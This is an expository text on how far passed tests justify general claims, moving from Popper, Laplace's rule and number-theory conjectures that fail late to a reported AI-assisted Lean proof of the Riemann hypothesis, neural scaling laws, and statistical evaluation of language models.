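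Norton thinks that Popper relied on induction without noticing. Popper counts a passed test as corroboration only if the prediction was risky, meaning that without the theory we would have expected a different result. Norton replies that such an expectation is already a rational prediction, which Salmon says Popper can't supply. He also repeats Hans Reichenbach's 1935 argument that no observation is certain, so a refutation is only as probable as the report behind it, and that scientists choose which new theories to try by judging which are promising.

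A follower of Popper can answer some of these objections. The "expected" result can simply be what the older theory implies, whether or not anyone believes that theory. Popper also treats accepting an observation report as a decision that people can reopen, so he doesn't need to assign the report a probability. Salmon's objection is harder to answer because it concerns how people use a theory after testing it.

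Norton's history of relativity gives an example of how scientists handle this. In 1925 the American physicist Dayton Miller reported an experiment that contradicted Einstein's special theory. Popper praised Einstein for saying that he would give up the theory if the result held up. Norton adds that Einstein wrote that there was practically no chance of Miller being right, and that he would happily bet on it. In offering to bet, Einstein was making a judgement about future tests as well as reporting on past ones.

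Norton says that facts about the subject matter support such judgements. In a mature science, he says, these facts support one another in a tangled network that doesn't rest on any single principle. A sceptic can still doubt the whole network at once, since nobody has checked any part of it against future readings.

None of these philosophers gives the engineer a reason to trust the formula without assuming anything about untested cases, and Hume's argument rules out any such reason. If she is willing to make an assumption about those cases, however, she can calculate how strongly 1,000 passes support the formula.

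### The 3/n limit

Suppose that the formula fails in some fixed proportion p of cases, and that the experimenter picks n cases at random, independently of one another. Each case passes with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all n pass is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 1%, the chance of 1,000 passes in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. After 1,000 passes, a failure rate of 1% is therefore hard to believe. The usual convention is to reject every rate that would have given the observed run a chance of less than 5%. The highest rate that remains satisfies

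(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 passes, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.3%. After 100 it is about 3%, and after 10 it is 26% by the exact equation and 30% by the approximation. Showing in this way that a formula fails in fewer than one case in a million would take about three million passes.

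The 95% figure describes how reliable the method is. If the true failure rate is above 0.3%, a run of 1,000 passes will happen less than 5% of the time, so the method will seldom set the limit too low. The calculation doesn't give a 95% probability that this particular formula's failure rate is below 0.3%. Finding that probability would require a starting probability for each possible rate.

An experimenter can easily break the assumptions without noticing. Suppose she takes 100 readings on each of ten springs from a factory. If a bad spring fails at every extension and a good one never fails, the 1,000 readings count as only ten independent trials, and the limit on the proportion of bad springs is 26%, not 0.3%. She also has to count every trial, including any she is tempted to discard, and her gauge must be able to detect a failure.

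The cases must also come from the population she wants to know about. If she picks extensions at random between 0 and 10 cm, the limit applies to extensions in that range under the same conditions. It doesn't apply at 12 cm, or to a spring that has rusted for a year.

Even within the range, a formula with a low failure rate can fail every time at particular values. For example, it could fail at every extension below 0.3 mm, which is 0.3% of 10 cm, and 1,000 random readings would still have about a 5% chance of missing that stretch. A single exact value has no length, so even if the experimenter knew that the failure rate was zero, the colleague's exception at exactly x = 4 could still be real.

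### Laplace's rule

In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated the chance that, after n passes, the next trial will also pass. He assumed that every failure rate between 0 and 1 is equally probable before the first trial.

On this assumption, the chance that the first n trials all pass is the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over all values of p from 0 to 1, which is 1/(n + 1). Popper gets the same figure in an appendix by counting. The number of passes in n trials can be anything from 0 to n. If these n + 1 possibilities are equally probable, each has a chance of 1/(n + 1), including the one in which every trial passes. Carnap preferred the same method for the emeralds.

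The chance that the first n + m trials all pass is likewise 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing this by the chance that the first n pass gives the chance that the next m will pass, given that the first n did:

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

| Passes so far | Next trial passes | Next 1,000 all pass | Next million all pass | All future trials pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.011 | 0.00001 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0 |
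| 1,000,000 | 0.999999 | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0 |

After 1,000 passes, the next test is almost certain to pass, but the chance that the next 1,000 all pass is only about one half. In general, a run of passes has about an even chance of doubling in length. This much caution seems sensible for someone who knows nothing else about the subject, but it is far too much for tests of a metal spring.

The last column is more disturbing because the fraction approaches zero as m grows. By Laplace's rule, then, a universal claim about infinitely many cases has zero chance of being true, however many tests the formula has passed. This may not matter to an engineer, since her machine will make only finitely many movements.

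The probability that the failure rate is exactly zero is itself zero because of the starting assumption. If all rates from 0 to 1 are equally probable before testing, a rate of exactly zero is one point among infinitely many, and passing tests can't raise its probability above zero.

### Giving the law a chance

Suppose instead that we set aside a probability q for the hypothesis that the formula never fails, and spread only the remaining 1 − q evenly over the possible failure rates. If the formula never fails, it is certain to pass n tests. If it has some unknown failure rate, its chance of passing them all is 1/(n + 1), as before. By the ordinary rules of probability, after n passes the chance that it never fails is

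q/(q + (1 − q)/(n + 1)), which simplifies to q(n + 1)/(qn + 1).

| Starting probability q | After 10 passes | After 1,000 passes | After 1,000,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in a million | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.9999 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.92 | 0.999 | 0.999999 |

If the law starts with a probability of 1 in 100, 1,000 passes raise that probability to 91%. The chance that the next 1,000 tests all pass is then about 95.5%, compared with 50% if the law starts at zero. So two people who accept the same readings and calculate correctly can disagree completely about whether the law is true, if one starts from zero and the other doesn't.

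Popper gave universal laws a starting probability of zero. He argued in the same appendix that, with no information about the world, the only reasonable assumption is that each case is independent of the others. If each has, say, a 99.9% chance of fitting the law, the probability that 10,000 cases all fit is about 1 in 22,000, and it approaches zero as the number of cases grows. Assuming that one case makes another more probable would mean assuming some connection between them, which he said is a hypothesis about the world and can't be part of logic. He also rejected Wrinch and Jeffreys's proposal to give simple laws a higher starting probability.

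Popper also argued from coin tosses. For any record of tosses, one can invent a law that fits them all and predicts heads next, and another that fits them all and predicts tails. Jeffreys had shown that if a law starts with a probability above zero and keeps passing tests, the probability that its next prediction is right must approach 1. Popper concluded that after enough tosses both heads and tails would be nearly certain, which is absurd.

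This argument fails because the number of tosses that counts as enough differs from law to law. Suppose a law starts with a probability of one in a million and all its predictions come true. Just before each toss, its prediction had some chance of being right. The product of those chances can't be less than one in a million, because the law implies all the predictions. At most 19 of the chances can therefore be 1/2 or lower, since twenty halvings give less than a millionth. But these low chances can come at any point in the run, and one of them could be for the next toss. Both laws can therefore satisfy Jeffreys's result without making heads and tails nearly certain on the same toss.

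So we can consistently give a law a positive starting probability, but Popper was right that logic alone doesn't supply one. An experimenter who gives F = 50x a good chance from the start is relying on what she knows about metal springs, and someone who knew nothing about springs would have no reason to agree with her.

Passed tests also don't make y = 2x more probable relative to rivals, such as the colleague's formula, that agree with it at every tested value. A rival that starts out a thousand times less probable than y = 2x will still be a thousand times less probable after a million passed tests.

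### Number patterns that fail late

Long runs of passed tests have misled people in mathematics, where one can sometimes find out what happens in the untested cases. The formula n² + n + 41, a variant of one that Leonhard Euler studied, gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39. After these forty passes, Laplace's rule puts the chance of another prime at 41/42, or about 98%. But at n = 40 the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Anyone who looked at the formula could have predicted a failure, because at n = 41 all three terms are multiples of 41.

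George Pólya's conjecture of 1919 lasted much longer. Pólya suggested that among the whole numbers from 1 up to any limit of 2 or more, those with an even number of prime factors never outnumber those with an odd number. Repeated factors are counted separately, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three, and 1 has zero, which is even. Up to 10 there are five numbers of each kind. Up to 20 there are twelve with an odd number of prime factors and eight with an even number.

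The conjecture holds for every limit from 2 to 906,150,256. After those passes, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 906,150,257 chance of failure at the next number, yet the conjecture fails there.

The rule does so badly here because its assumptions don't hold. The trials are far from independent, since raising the limit by one changes the lead by only one, and a comfortable lead at one limit therefore guarantees a pass at the next. The first 906 million limits are also not a random sample of all limits. No such sample is possible, because there is no way to pick from all the whole numbers with equal chances. Any search, however long, covers only small numbers, and a pattern can depend on the numbers being small.

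The Mertens conjecture, which Franz Mertens published in 1897, is about the running total of a score given to each whole number. The score is 0 if the number is divisible by the square of a prime. Otherwise, it is +1 if the number has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The conjecture is that for every n above 1, the total from 1 to n is less than √n in size. For example, the total up to 10 is −1, and √10 is about 3.2.

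In 1985 Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved that the conjecture is false, but their proof doesn't identify a number at which it fails. Greg Hurst later checked every n up to 10¹⁶ and found no failure. For n above 200 in that range, the total stays below about 0.6 times √n, well under the limit.

A critic who claimed only that the formula y = 2x "fails somewhere" needed a contrary reading to prove it. In mathematics, the same kind of claim can be proved without an example, because a proof can work from the definitions instead of checking each case.

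### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis has also passed an enormous number of checks, but no proof has been generally accepted. The zeta function starts from the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s for which the sum has no finite value. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann suggested that, apart from well-understood exceptions, every s at which the function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, so these zeros would all lie on one vertical line on a graph of the complex numbers. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that the hypothesis implies the best possible limit on how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its expected value.

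Trudgian and Dave Platt carried out a record partial verification of the Riemann hypothesis. According to *Levent Alpöge's AI-assisted Riemann proof claim* (2026), people have checked more than 12 trillion zeros, and all of them are on the critical line. The Mertens conjecture passed about 800 times as many checks and is false, so someone who compared only the number of passed checks would have put more trust in the false conjecture.

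On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model, and it is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof's 17 million lines are probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written.

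Within a day, other mathematicians and programmers had checked the proof. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves exactly matches the hypothesis as experts had already stated it in Lean's standard library. Several separately written checkers then accepted every step.

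Trust in this result rests partly on experience, because people could have made mistakes in the checking programs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that AI models helped expose a number of bugs in such programs earlier that year. The standard precaution is to use several checkers, in the hope that they don't share a bug. Breitner went further and wrote a checker with a formal proof of its correctness.

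But a bug would be a different kind of problem from an untested zero, because if the steps are valid, the theorem covers the zeros nobody has computed as firmly as the first 12 trillion. This holds even though hardly anyone understands why the theorem is true. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages and was unreadable.

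The theorem also implies a weaker version of what Mertens believed. The total score can exceed √n, which is n to the power 0.5, but for any larger power, such as n to the power 0.51, it eventually stays below that power of n.

A proof about the zeros of the zeta function can cover every case because their positions follow from the function's definition. Nobody has a definition of a steel spring from which its behaviour follows. A physicist can prove that a weight on the spring will bounce with a certain rhythm if F = 50x, but has to measure the spring to find out whether F = 50x. Similarly, mathematicians can prove that a planet moves in an ellipse if the only force on it is an inverse-square pull towards the Sun and the planet doesn't escape. That theorem still holds, but astronomers had to observe Mercury to find out that Newton's law of gravity doesn't describe the real planets exactly.

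## Predicting large AI models from smaller ones

A company can often afford to train a very large language model only once. Its researchers have to choose the size of the model and the amount of training text beforehand, so they train many smaller models, fit a formula to the results and use it at a size nobody has tried. Such a formula, called a scaling law, relates a model's error to the model's size, its training data or the computation used to train it.

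### Loss, size and data

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. If the model gave probability p to the token that does come next, its error on that token is −ln p. The loss, L, is the average of this error over many tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted their losses with the formula

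L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β).

N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training text. The formula has five adjustable parameters of its own, which the fit set at E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited training text, because no model can predict exactly what someone will write next. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is from its limited training text. Making the model ten times as large divides the second term by 10^0.34, or about 2.2.

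DeepMind trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens of text. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993. Most of the loss above E comes from the third term, so Gopher should have been smaller and trained on more text. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about the same computation, and the formula gives that model a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.936. The lower loss corresponds to a rise in the typical probability of the right token from about 13.6% to 14.4%.

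Hoffmann and colleagues give a theoretical argument for splitting the loss into these three parts, but had to estimate the powers from the data. Theory for simpler cases suggested about 0.5 for both powers, well above the fitted values. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, say that the formula as a whole lacks a strong theoretical basis.

Like Dolbear's cricket formula, the formula gives impossible values when extended far enough. For 1,000 tokens of training text, the third term alone is about 59, but a model that has learned nothing and gives 32,000 possible tokens equal probability has a loss of only ln 32,000, or about 10.4. Bryant and Liu (2026) point out this fault in *Practical Scaling Laws*. They add that, with a fixed amount of data, the formula always predicts a lower loss for a larger model, although a network trained repeatedly on the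 same few examples can get worse as it grows. They also say that any such fit holds only for one family of models, one kind of training data and one way of training. The stated range should include these conditions along with the limits on N and D.

### Two sets of advice about size

Two years earlier, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI fitted pure power laws, which have no constant term like E. In one of them, doubling a model's size multiplies its loss by 0.95. They concluded that as the computation C increases, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of text as C^0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues found instead that both should grow at about the same rate, roughly as C^0.5.

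| Increase in computation | Kaplan: model | Kaplan: text | Hoffmann: model | Hoffmann: text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 29 times | 3.5 times | 10 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 times | 155 times | 6.5 times | 32 times | 32 times |

Companies followed the earlier advice. By early 2022 the largest models had 175 to 530 billion parameters, but most were trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

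Hoffmann and colleagues tested the two formulas where they gave different answers. For a budget of 10²¹ arithmetic operations, the 2020 formula gave a best model size of 4.68 billion parameters, and theirs gave 2.86 billion. They trained one model close to each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, with the same amount of computation as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. This was a bold extrapolation, since Gopher's budget was about 190 times the largest in one of their main sets of experiments. The test was imperfect because they had also improved the training procedure, and in smaller trials these improvements lowered the loss without any change in model size.

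Part of the disagreement came from how Kaplan and colleagues had trained their models. Researchers make the steps of gradient descent smaller towards the end of training, which lowers the loss. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model, so a loss recorded partway through a long run was higher than it would have been in a run planned to stop there. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that this made training on less text look worse than it is, and contributed to the advice to grow models faster than their training text. They add that most of the earlier models were very small, and that the best size follows a slightly curved trend.

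Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found another cause in how researchers counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the table that converts tokens into numbers, because this gave them cleaner trends. That table can hold most of a small model's parameters. With their vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a model with 2 layers and a width of 128 has about 0.4 million parameters outside the table and 6.4 million in it. A model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 has about 1,470 million outside and 80 million in it. The larger model has 3,750 times as many parameters as the smaller one without the table, but only 228 times as many with it.

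Pearce and Song simulated small models from the 2022 formula, counted their parameters in the 2020 way and got a power close to 0.73. Barkeshli and colleagues later reproduced the disagreement with real two-layer models by counting parameters with and without the embedding table. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) report in *Chinchilla Scaling* that other groups have confirmed that model size and the amount of training text should grow at similar rates, although one group found that higher-quality text calls for fewer tokens per parameter.

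This is an example of Duhem's problem. The recorded losses were real, but the advice also depended on the training schedule and on how model size was defined. Someone who gets a higher loss than predicted can always suspect poor training. A loss well below the prediction is harder to explain this way, because scaling laws are meant to describe the best loss that good training can achieve.

Kaplan and colleagues had also said that their trends must eventually fail, since text is never completely predictable. They estimated that this would happen at or before 8.6 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten. Training Gopher took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations.

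### Curves that agree on small models

The constant E makes little difference in a narrow range and a great deal outside it. Suppose the true loss is

L = 1.7 + 1.3·C^(−0.3),

where C is the computation in some convenient unit. Someone who leaves out the constant can draw a pure power law, L = 3·C^(−0.0852), that meets this curve at C = 1 and at C = 100.

| C | With the constant | Pure power law |
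|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.35 | 2.47 |
| 100 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 10,000 | 1.78 | 1.37 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.72 | 0.92 |

At C = 10 the curves differ by about 5%, so a few accurate readings in the middle of the range would distinguish them. A researcher with noisy readings, or readings only near the ends, could easily choose the wrong curve. At C = 1,000,000 the pure power law predicts a loss far below 1.7, the lower limit for any amount of computation. Its power is also much smaller, 0.085 instead of 0.3. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that leaving out the constant can make people underestimate the power by more than a factor of two in practice.

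In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best amount of text for each model size in three ways. They found the lowest loss for each amount of computation, compared models of different sizes at fixed amounts of computation, and used the fitted formula.

| Model size | Lowest losses | Fixed budgets | Fitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 8.0 billion tokens | 7.7 billion | 9.2 billion |
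| 10 billion | 205 billion | 220 billion | 410 billion |
| 1 trillion | 21 trillion | 27 trillion | 94 trillion |

The three methods nearly agree for the smallest model, but at a trillion parameters the highest estimate is more than four times the lowest. All three support using much more text than Gopher had, which was the practical question in 2022, but they would be a poor basis for deciding how much text a trillion-parameter model needs. Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed that the trend bends at large compute budgets and left this for later work, so they already had some evidence against a simple power law.

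### Forecasting losses in particle physics

A more thorough test comes from physics. Particles that collide in an accelerator produce narrow sprays of other particles, called jets. Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026), in *Predict before you train*, trained networks to identify what kind of process a jet came from. They fitted the 2022 formula to 136 small runs, the largest using 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. They then trained five larger models and compared their losses with the formula's predictions.

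| Parameters | Computation, relative to the largest fitted run | Measured loss | Predicted loss | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 5 times | 0.7859 | 0.7807 | −0.66% |
| 35 million | 10 times | 0.7706 | 0.7732 | +0.34% |
| 67 million | 19 times | 0.7675 | 0.7678 | +0.04% |
| 126 million | 37 times | 0.7634 | 0.7633 | −0.02% |
| 397 million | 113 times | 0.7583 | 0.7567 | −0.22% |

These errors are very small, but the highest loss is only about 3.6% above the lowest, so an error of 0.66% is a fair fraction of the whole improvement. Even so, the formula predicted the order correctly and came within 0.22% for the most distant model. The test also changed a training condition, since the larger models went through the data about 2.8 times while the fitted runs didn't complete one pass.

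The success doesn't show that the formula's five parameters have their true values. Uslu and colleagues could not determine the constant E, because anything from 0 to about 0.2 fitted almost equally well if they adjusted the other parameters to match. The choice of E would matter more at still larger scales. Their results also differ greatly from those for language models. For jets, the best model size grows only as about C^0.21, where C is the amount of computation, so nearly all extra computation should go into more data. Applying the rule for language models would have made the networks far too large for the available computation.

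### Comparing formulas on held-out runs

In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, the terms for size and data simply add up. Going from 1 billion to 2 billion parameters therefore lowers the loss by 0.074 whether the model has seen a little text or a great deal. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, checked this in a collection of 404 training runs called Farseer and found that it was wrong. Increasing size and data together lowered the loss by more than the separate effects would suggest. They added one parameter, k, to allow for this:

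L = (A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β))^k + E.

If k is 1, this is the older formula. In their main fits k came out between 0.31 and 0.45.

They then divided the runs into 14 groups by the number of tokens per parameter, held out the eight runs in each group that had used the most computation, and fitted several formulas to the runs that had used less. The table gives the formulas' average errors on the 112 held-out runs, in per cent. "Short", "medium" and "long" training mean roughly 2 to 7, 10 to 40 and 56 to 158 tokens per parameter.

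| Formula | Adjustable parameters | Short | Medium | Long | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms added (k = 1) | 5 | 1.52 | 3.47 | 1.94 | 2.34 |
| With k | 6 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Farseer formula | 9 | 0.46 | 1.20 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Separate power law for each group | 42 | 1.32 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

The number of parameters didn't determine how well a formula predicted. One extra parameter cut the error to about a quarter, but the formula with nine did slightly worse than the one with six. Akaike's criterion wouldn't have been enough to choose between the formulas, because it isn't meant for extrapolation. The method with 42 parameters uses three for each of its 14 groups. It was the best for medium training, but it can't predict anything for a number of tokens per parameter outside those groups.

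A close fit within the tested range was also a poor guide to accuracy beyond it. In a second collection, which Videau and colleagues produced themselves, the older formula had an average error of 0.81% between the tested values and 5.17% for models beyond them in both size and data. The new formula's average errors were 0.33% and 0.70%. Videau and colleagues had studied the shape of the losses in Farseer before settling on their formula, so the second collection is useful independent evidence. But its test beyond the range had only three runs, and on the corresponding Farseer test the new formula was hardly better than the older one, with an error of 2.31% against 2.46%. The new formula also helped little with computer code and the original 2022 measurements, where k was closer to 1.

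Held-out runs can also mislead if researchers choose among many models with too few tests. In *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models*, Hog, Mallik and colleagues (2026) studied more than 6,000 training runs of networks that make predictions from tables of data. At each level of computation, they selected the runs that scored best on a few sets of real data, then checked those runs on another set. The selected runs usually did worse there, because some had scored well by luck. To make this effect as small as the formula's ordinary error, they needed eight sets of data for one measure of accuracy and twenty for another. A scaling law fitted to the lucky scores could match them closely and still overestimate how well larger models will perform.

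### From loss to test scores

Most people who use a language model care more about whether it can answer questions or write working programs than about its average loss. Researchers therefore try to predict scores on particular tasks from the loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores on 18 of them (39%) followed a simple, predictable trend. On the others, scores got worse as the loss improved, went up and down, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend.

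A model's accuracy can jump suddenly even when its loss changes smoothly. Suppose a model must produce a ten-token answer, and each token has the same probability p of being right, independently of the others. The answer counts as correct only if all ten tokens are right, which has probability p¹⁰.

| p for each token | Loss, −ln p | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
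| 0.70 | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% |

Someone who tested only the models in the first two rows might conclude that they would never learn the task. Giving credit for each correct token would reveal the progress, but Lourie and colleagues note that changing the measure doesn't remove every jump. A model gets a multiple-choice question right only when it gives the right answer the highest probability, so that probability can rise from 10% to 30% without changing the score if a wrong answer still has 40%.

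Averaging can also hide large changes in rare skills. If one token in 10,000 depends on a certain kind of mathematics, a model could reduce its loss on those tokens by 5, an enormous improvement, and its average loss would fall by only 0.0005. Kaplan and colleagues raised this possibility in 2020, comparing it to economic growth, which can look smooth even while inventions transform an industry.

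The trends also depended on how researchers measured the loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama, on a task of answering questions in a conversation. The RedPajama models reached good scores sooner when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models did when it was measured on computer code. On a common-sense task, scores went up and down in one study but followed a clean trend in a second study that used a different set-up, including a different number of answer choices.

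Some of these failures are less serious than they look. In one study, a yes-or-no task called BoolQ showed no trend because the models covered too narrow a range of losses, but a trend appeared in a study with a wider range. Lourie and colleagues looked for one simple kind of trend, so a score that jumps might still follow a more complicated formula. For jets, Uslu and colleagues found that a lower loss went with better results on both tasks they tried. But a researcher who wants to predict a task score has to test that prediction separately, even if the formula for the loss has passed every test.

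### Are break points a repair or a better law?

On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, a pure power law is a straight line. Some measurements follow one line for a while and then bend towards another. A formula can include such a bend, or break point. For example,

y = x^(−0.1)·[1 + (x/1,000)⁴]^(−0.1)

has a break at x = 1,000. Well below it, the bracket is almost exactly 1 and y falls as x^(−0.1). Well above it, y falls as x^(−0.5).

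| x | Without the break | With the break |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.631 | 0.631 |
| 1,000 | 0.501 | 0.468 |
| 10,000 | 0.398 | 0.158 |
| 100,000 | 0.316 | 0.050 |

At x = 100 the two formulas differ by one part in 100,000, so no realistic set of training runs up to that point would reveal the break. But at x = 10,000 the straight line is wrong by a factor of 2.5.

*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general formula that allows breaks in the trend when size, data, training time and other quantities change together. They fitted the formula to smaller runs and tested it on larger ones. Its predictions, which included some task scores, were the most accurate on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. On the losses from the 2022 study, its typical error was about 0.4%, compared with 1.7% for the older formula.

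This is good evidence that the breaks describe something real. The formula also succeeded on an artificial task in which a network must learn that the answer depends on just 4 of 40 binary digits. The network makes no visible progress for hundreds of steps and then improves quickly, which a single power law can't describe. To predict the improvement, however, Caballero and colleagues needed some measurements close enough to the break, because their formula can't predict a bend that hasn't begun to show in the data.

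The first objection to break points is their flexibility. With one variable, each break usually adds three parameters, for its position, its sharpness and the change in slope. Caballero and colleagues prove that with enough breaks, their formula can approximate any continuous, positive curve over a limited range as closely as one likes. Saying that some such formula fits is therefore no more falsifiable than saying that some polynomial of high enough degree fits. If a large model's result doesn't match the prediction, a defender can always add a break just before that point, but the change would be ad hoc unless it led to a new test.

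Flexibility alone doesn't explain the good results, though. Caballero and colleagues tried three rival formulas that could match just as many curves, and these usually predicted worse. Their preferred formula builds in restrictions, such as a limit on how much a model of fixed size can improve with more data. To choose the number of breaks, they set aside some of the larger runs within the fitted data before looking at the final test. Once they had fixed that number and fitted the curve, any new run could refute it.

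Bryant and Liu repaired the 2022 formula by requiring the loss to stay below that of a model that has learned nothing, and by adding a term for the harm from making a model too large for its data. They added no break points. When data are plentiful and nothing repeats, their formula reduces to nearly the old one, much as van der Waals's equation reduces to Boyle's law. With eight parameters, it beat all its competitors, including an earlier formula with two breaks and nine parameters, in 16 of 18 tests on larger runs or larger sets of data. This kind of repair is easier to trust because each change had a reason besides fitting the measurements.

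A break added to a formula after a failed prediction can still become part of a good law, but one failure isn't enough to determine where the break is or how steeply y falls after it. Suppose a researcher expected 0.398 at x = 10,000 and measured 0.158. A break at 1,000, after which y falls as x^(−0.5), fits the measurement. So does a break at about 3,200, after which y falls as x^(−0.9). At x = 100,000, the first predicts 0.050 and the second 0.020. The researcher can choose between them by training a few more models between 1,000 and 10,000, which costs much less than training one at 100,000 and finding out that the break was in the wrong place.

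## Testing claims about what a trained model does on new inputs

Suppose a company has trained a language model to answer customers' questions. Before releasing it, the company claims that the model answers 98% of such questions correctly, that it can translate a contract into Polish, and that it never reveals one customer's address to another. All three claims go beyond the trials the company has run, but they need different evidence.

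"It can translate a contract into Polish" is an existential claim, so one good translation proves it. "It never gives out another customer's address" is a universal claim, so one leaked address refutes it, but no number of answers without a leak can prove it. The 98% figure is a claim about a proportion, like the claim that a coin is fair. No single answer can prove or refute it, so the company needs to test a random sample of questions and decide beforehand which results would count against the claim.

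Chance complicates the claims about "can" and "never". Most chatbots pick each token at random, using probabilities from the model that are normally all above zero, though many are tiny. Unless the developer cuts off the least likely tokens, the model could produce any text that fits within its length limit, including a perfect Polish contract and every customer's address. Read literally, every "can" claim about producing a text would then be true and every "never" claim false. For its claims to be useful, the company has to state how often the model produces the text in question.

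### Showing that a model can do something

Before accepting one good translation as proof, the company should rule out copying and luck. If the contract and its translation were in the training text, the model may have memorised them, so a contract written last week is a better test. A model is unlikely to translate a long contract well by luck, but it would get about a quarter of four-option exam questions right by guessing.

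A low success rate can be enough if someone can recognise a success. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success in 3,000. If the task is to write a proof that a computer can check, a company can run all 3,000 attempts and keep one that passes. But if the task is to translate a document into Polish, a customer who doesn't read Polish can't tell which translation is good.

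Failures are harder to interpret, because a differently worded request may work after ten others have produced bad translations. The claim that the model can do a task is therefore as hard to refute as the claim that the formula fails somewhere, unless someone limits the search to, say, 100 attempts with a stated list of prompts. The claim that the model can't do a task covers every prompt, but people often make it after trying only a few.

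*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) discusses an even broader claim, that how people's lives turn out is fundamentally unpredictable. Some researchers wondered whether this was true after the Fragile Families Challenge, in which sociologists invited researchers to predict young people's life outcomes and all the models did poorly. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that the low scores support the claim only if we can rule out other explanations, such as too few cases or missing information about the families.

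### What a held-out score supports

To estimate how often the model is right, the company keeps some questions out of training and counts how many of them the model answers correctly. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify applying this score to new questions. The test questions must be independent of the model, so the company can't have trained on them. They must be independent random draws from the same source as the new questions, and there must be enough of them.

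With 98 correct answers out of 100, a 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 93% to 99.4%. With 980 out of 1,000, it runs from 96.9% to 98.7%. A company can break the independence condition without cheating, for example by testing fifty versions of the model and releasing the one with the highest score. That score is probably a little too high, because it was probably due partly to luck.

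When the conditions hold, the method works for questions on any subject and for any model, however strange its inner workings. This doesn't conflict with the no-free-lunch theorem, because a random sample measures how well one model suits one source of questions, while the theorem gives equal weight to every possible source. The company still has to assume that the untested cases, including future questions, will come from the same source.

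Distribution shift breaks that assumption. Suppose 95% of the test questions were short and the rest were long, and the model got 99% of the short ones and 79% of the long ones right. The overall score is 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 79% = 98%. If half of the customers' questions are long, the score drops to 89%, although the model hasn't changed. The company can correct for this because it knows the score for each kind of question, but not for a kind of question that was never in the test.

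A held-out score can also measure the wrong thing. Coston describes how St George's Medical School had to withdraw an admissions algorithm. Its developers had trained it on earlier admissions decisions, and it had learned to screen out women and racial minorities. Held-out decisions from the same years wouldn't have exposed this, because an algorithm that reproduced the bias in them would have scored well.

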